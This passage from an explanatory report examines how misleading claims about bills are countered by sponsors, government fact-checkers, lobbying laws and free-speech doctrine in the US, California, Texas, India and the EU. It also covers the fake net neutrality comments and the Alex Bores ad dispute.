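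Sponsors also mix corrections with predictions. In his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener answered the warning that companies would leave California by writing that such predictions "have consistently proven false". Even if he was right about earlier laws, that didn't prove what SB 1047 would do. A sponsor's reply is most useful when it quotes the clause and gives the date of that version of the bill, because then readers don't have to trust the sponsor.

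### Governments as fact-checkers

In February 2019 the European Commission defended its proposed copyright directive, which would make platforms such as YouTube liable for copyrighted material their users uploaded, in a post on the blogging site Medium. The Commission cast the directive's opponents as the mob in the headline, "how the mob was told to save the dragon and slay the knight". It withdrew the post within days and apologized for its language.

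The insult drew the attention, but the Commission's position on the main dispute was also shaky. Critics said that platforms would have to install upload filters, software that blocks material before it appears. The Commission denied that the directive required filters, and the text named no technology. But in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice, while upholding the rule, found that platforms handling large numbers of uploads would in practice have to use automatic filtering, as critics had predicted. It is hard to say what the post changed, since the European Parliament approved the directive the month after the post appeared, by 348 votes to 274.

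In 2017, two offices at the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) published conflicting myth-and-fact sheets on net neutrality, so a member of the public who went to the agency for the facts could have found both. One came from Ajit Pai's office and the other from Commissioner Mignon Clyburn's. Pai had called the 2015 order a "radical departure" from bipartisan policy. Clyburn's sheet labelled that claim "False" and pointed out that Republican chairmen had supported net neutrality protections. Their support was relevant, but whether a change is radical is a matter of opinion.

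Brendan Carr, then in the FCC's minority, did the same in October 2023. *The FCC's Plan to Take Over the Internet* (Carr, 2023) lists thirteen "myths" about the new Title II proposal. Only one of his answers cites a specific paragraph of the plan, using paragraph 104 as proof that the FCC was proposing to regulate prices. That is the right way to support such a claim, because readers can look up the paragraph, though the order the FCC adopted in 2024 renounced price regulation. Some other answers could also be checked, such as his point that Title II would remove the Federal Trade Commission's authority over broadband. Most were forecasts or judgments about whether the plan was good for rural areas, competition or innovation. One "fact" was a prediction by former Obama administration lawyers that the Supreme Court would strike the plan down. Nobody could have known in 2023 whether a court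 would do so, though a lower court did in 2025.

India's government went further by trying to give its fact-checks legal force. In April 2023 it amended its internet rules so that platforms risked losing their legal protection for users' posts if they left up material that a government fact-check unit had identified as "fake or false or misleading". The rule covered anything about the central government's business, which would include its bills. The comedian Kunal Kamra and several media organizations challenged it.

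In January 2024, two judges of the Bombay High Court disagreed over a rule that let an Indian government fact-checking unit label claims about the government's work false. The government named the unit that March, and the Supreme Court suspended it a day later. In September a third judge sided with the challengers, and the High Court struck the rule down as a violation of free speech and equality. The challengers did not need to show that the unit's verdicts would be wrong. Under the rule, a ministry proposing a bill could have decided which criticisms of it were false, and platforms would have had strong reason to remove them.

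### Is it illegal to deceive a lawmaker?

Several laws forbid lying to legislators or officials, but enforcement is rare and the federal law barely touches lobbying.

| Law | Whom it covers | What it forbids | Known enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Government Code 86205, on deception | Lobbyists and lobbying firms | Deceiving state officials about a material fact | None |
| The same section, on fake support | The same, and from January 2027 their employers | Faking public opinion, or using a name without consent | One fine of $2,000 |
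| Texas Government Code 305.021 | Any person | Knowingly giving legislators or officials false statements to influence legislation | None |
| Federal false-statements law, as applied to Congress | Any person | False statements in administrative matters and committee investigations | Does not reach ordinary lobbying |

California's ban on deception by lobbyists covers "any material fact pertinent to any pending or proposed legislative or administrative action", according to the *Lobbying Manual* (2019) of the Fair Political Practices Commission, which enforces the state's lobbying and campaign finance laws. The ban does not apply to founders who sign a letter or scientists who write op-eds, unless they are also paid lobbyists. It better fits the unsigned documents that lobbyists gave senators about AB 375, which claimed that the bill would stop broadband providers from reporting a planned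 terrorist attack. But the commission would probably have had to show that the lobbyists meant to deceive, and the lobbyists could have argued that the meaning of a bill is a legal opinion, not a "fact".

The one fine was for breaking the rule against fake support. In August 2011 Lori Kammerer, a Sacramento lobbyist, wrote to legislators on behalf of the Coalition of Small and Disabled Veteran Businesses, asking for help to stop the state's prison industries from expanding their food business. California required a lobbying coalition to have at least ten members sharing the cost, and only two businesses had paid. According to the Fair Political Practices Commission's *Stipulation, Decision and Order*, the coalition was therefore "fictitious", although more than ten businesses had been interested. Nobody alleged that the letter misdescribed a measure. The maximum penalty was $5,000, and the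 commission could find no comparable cases to guide it.

The Fair Political Practices Commission's other lobbying cases are mostly about paperwork. In 2026 it fined Creative Artists Agency, a Hollywood talent agency, $300 for one late report. The commission's next quarterly update listed no significant lobbying cases.

AB 1736, which Governor Newsom signed on 13 July 2026, extends the ban on fake support to companies and groups that employ lobbyists. Both chambers passed it without opposition, according to *Legislative Update* (Nakano, 2026), a memo by the commission's lawyer. The ban on deceiving officials about facts still covers only lobbyists and their firms. The final text, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1736* (2026), applies the new ban to a "lobbying employer", whereas the law defines "lobbyist employer", but a court would almost certainly read the two terms as the same. The law also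 doesn't cover lobbying of local agencies, so it would probably not have applied to the emails against Southern California's gas rules.

Assemblymember Gail Pellerin, who wrote AB 1736, made a false claim to legislators in support of it. She wrote that the FCC had received "over 22 million comments from bots" in 2017. That was roughly the total number of comments. Nearly 18 million of them were fake, and many of the fakes used real people's names. The staff analysis, California Assembly Committee on Elections' *AB 1736* (2026), printed her statement and gave the correct figures a page later, but didn't point out the conflict. Eleven weeks later, the California Senate Committee on Elections and Constitutional Amendments' *AB 1736* (2026) repeated her statement without the correct figures. Wiener, who wrote California's net neutrality law, chaired that committee.

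The error didn't change what the bill did, and Pellerin probably believed the claim was true. But a lobbyist who knowingly told senators the same thing might have broken section 86205, which doesn't apply to legislators. Members of Congress have broader protection, because the Constitution bars anyone from suing or prosecuting them for what they say in debate. This protection covers Senator Thune's statement on the Senate floor that only companies could be prosecuted under the RESTRICT Act.

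### Texas and the federal law

Texas has a much wider law. The Texas Ethics Commission's *Registration of Lobbyists* (2023) reproduces section 305.021, which applies to any "person", including companies and clubs. It forbids knowingly making a false statement to a legislator, an official or their staff to influence legislation. It also forbids getting a document to them that you know contains a false statement, unless you tell them the truth in writing. A knowing violation is a Class A misdemeanor, punishable by up to a year in jail. Any county or district attorney can prosecute, and any Texan can ask a Travis County court for an injunction.

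The closest thing to a test came in 2017, when state representative Gina Hinojosa asked the Travis County prosecutor to investigate thousands of letters supporting private school vouchers. She said the letters seemed to carry the names of people who opposed vouchers, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin lawmaker asks DA to investigate claims of fradulent letter-writing campaign*. A defender of the campaign told The Texas Tribune (2017) that the senders had clicked on an education ad and then on another that let them write to their representative. Legislators struggled to confirm this. There is no public sign that a prosecution followed, and the dispute was about who had sent the letters, not what they claimed about a bill.

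The federal false-statements law, 18 U.S.C. 1001, carries up to five years in prison for most lies to the executive branch. In 1995 the Supreme Court ruled that an older version did not cover the courts, which also cast doubt on its use for lies to Congress. A 1996 act restored prosecutions for lies to Congress, but only in administrative matters, such as payment claims and required filings, and in "any investigation or review" carried out under a committee's authority. The Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual* and *Lying to Congress* (Wallace, 1998), a Congressional Research Service report, both describe these limits. An earlier draft of the act would have exempted "any non-administrative matter" outside authorized investigations.

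So a lobbyist who tells a senator over lunch that a bill would jail programmers does not break this law, even if the lobbyist knows the claim is false. The limit is justified because ordinary people would hesitate to write to Congress if a mistake might bring a criminal investigation. But it leaves some cases unclear. When the FCC's inspector general suspected officials of lying to two senators about the supposed cyberattack, prosecutors declined to act. They could have had many reasons, but it was debatable whether a letter from two senators counted as a committee's investigation.

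### Free speech limits

Legislators could not easily close these gaps with a general ban on false claims about bills, mainly because of the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, had falsely said at a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor. The Stolen Valor Act made that a crime, and the Court struck the act down by six votes to three.

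Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for four of the six justices who ruled against the act. He said earlier decisions allowing punishment for false speech had involved fraud, defamation or some other harm, whereas this act, in the U.S. Supreme Court summary, "targets falsity and nothing more". *Instant Analysis*, a law professor's blog post (Blackman 2012), highlights Kennedy's view that the government could not show "why counterspeech would not suffice". Justices Breyer and Kagan agreed with the result on narrower grounds, so Kennedy's broad reasoning did not have a majority. Congress then rewrote the act to cover only people who lie about medals to get money or some other tangible benefit, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Alvarez*.

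Counterspeech was an easy answer to Alvarez's lie about receiving a medal, since anyone could check a list of recipients. Anyone can read a bill too, but experiments on the "death panels" claim found that the effect of a correction can fade within a week. That is a reason to repeat corrections, but it would not persuade a court that punishing false claims is necessary.

A later case involved a law closer to a ban on false claims about bills. Minnesota made it a crime to spread a false statement about the effect of a ballot question, knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. Groups that campaigned against school funding measures sued, and in *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014) a federal appeals court struck the law down. One of its concerns was that anyone could file a complaint, so a campaign could tie up its opponents in legal proceedings just before a vote. The Texas provision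 that lets citizens seek injunctions carries a similar risk. But courts have been more willing to punish lies told directly to officials than lies told to the public, so the Texas law would have a better chance of surviving a challenge.

California courts can correct the state's official guide to ballot measures before it is printed. Any voter can ask a judge to change or delete material in the guide, but the judge needs clear and convincing proof that the material is false or misleading. This works because the state publishes the guide and sets a date for objections. Ordinary bills have no equivalent, and a federal court will not interpret a bill that Congress has not passed.

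### Why the fake comments led to penalties

Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media, the lead generators in the net neutrality case, agreed to pay New York $4.4 million in penalties and surrendered profits, according to Next TV. They owed the money because they had faked people's consent to comments sent in their names, whether or not the comments were accurate. With real consent, the same comments would have been lawful even if all their claims about Title II were wrong.

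New York found that the broadband companies that paid for the campaign had broken no law. Its attorney general, Letitia James, recommended that advocacy groups check for valid consent, that agencies block unauthorized bulk submissions, and that lawmakers strengthen the rules against deceptive comments. The first two would make it easier to know who is commenting, but officials would still have to check what the comments claim.

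### The letter from Alex Bores's campaign

A politician can threaten to sue over a false claim about himself. In January 2026, Alex Bores's campaign sent a cease-and-desist letter to Think Big, an affiliate of the super PAC Leading the Future. According to Bores (2026), Leading the Future had named him its main target in November 2025 and said three weeks later that it would spend at least $10 million against him.

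The letter concerned an ad claiming that Bores had made hundreds of thousands of dollars at Palantir "building and selling the tech for ICE". He denied ever working on the ICE contract and called the claim defamatory. City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026) had found that his time at Palantir overlapped with the contract, which doesn't show that he worked on it. His campaign also wrote to television stations, which can be the more effective threat because American broadcasters must carry candidates' own ads but can refuse ads from outside groups and can be liable for what those ads say.

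Think Big, which had recorded spending $326,000 on the ad, did not back down. Josh Vlasto, who worked with both groups, demanded that Bores disclose everything he had done at Palantir. It was unclear whether any station would drop the ad. Bores lost the primary five months later, though his campaign considered the group's attention a net benefit.

Vlasto also said that Bores's legislation would "hand AI oversight to Albany bureaucrats". Bores would have had no grounds to threaten a lawsuit over that, even if it had been a false claim about the RAISE Act, because defamation law protects the reputations of people and organizations, not bills.

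### Europe's rules on political ads

EU Regulation 2024/900, on the transparency and targeting of political advertising, has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It covers ads designed to influence "a legislative or regulatory process" as well as elections. An ad must carry a label that names its sponsor, identifies the vote or proposal it concerns, and links to a notice with details such as the amount spent. Online advertisers can target people only with data those people provided themselves and separately agreed to have used for political ads. The regulation bans profiling based on sensitive data, such as religion or political opinions. These rules would have prohibited the targeting used in the Commission's 2023 ads for Chat Control.

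The regulation does not require ads to be true, so an advertiser could still claim that the EU was about to ban encryption, as long as the label was correct. But labels would have helped in the debate over California's AB 375, when anonymous ads warned of pop-ups and hackers. Texas already requires paid "legislative advertising" to be labeled as such and to name the person who bought it, according to the Texas Ethics Commission. The state's definition of the term lists newspapers, broadcasts, pamphlets and billboards but does not mention the internet.

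Google and Meta, the largest online advertising companies, responded by ending political ads in the EU. Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying them before the rules applied. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would end political, electoral and "social issue" ads there that October. Both complained that the rules were too broad or too uncertain to work with. They may also have judged that a small line of business was not worth the risk of fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

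If the companies enforce it well, their withdrawal stops misleading ads about EU bills on those platforms, but it also stops accurate ones. A group with few followers can no longer pay Meta to show its answer to people who have seen a false claim. Someone with a large following can still post the claim for free, and the regulation doesn't cover unpaid personal opinions. Most of the false claims about Chat Control in 2025 spread through unpaid posts, so labels on ads would have done little to stop them.
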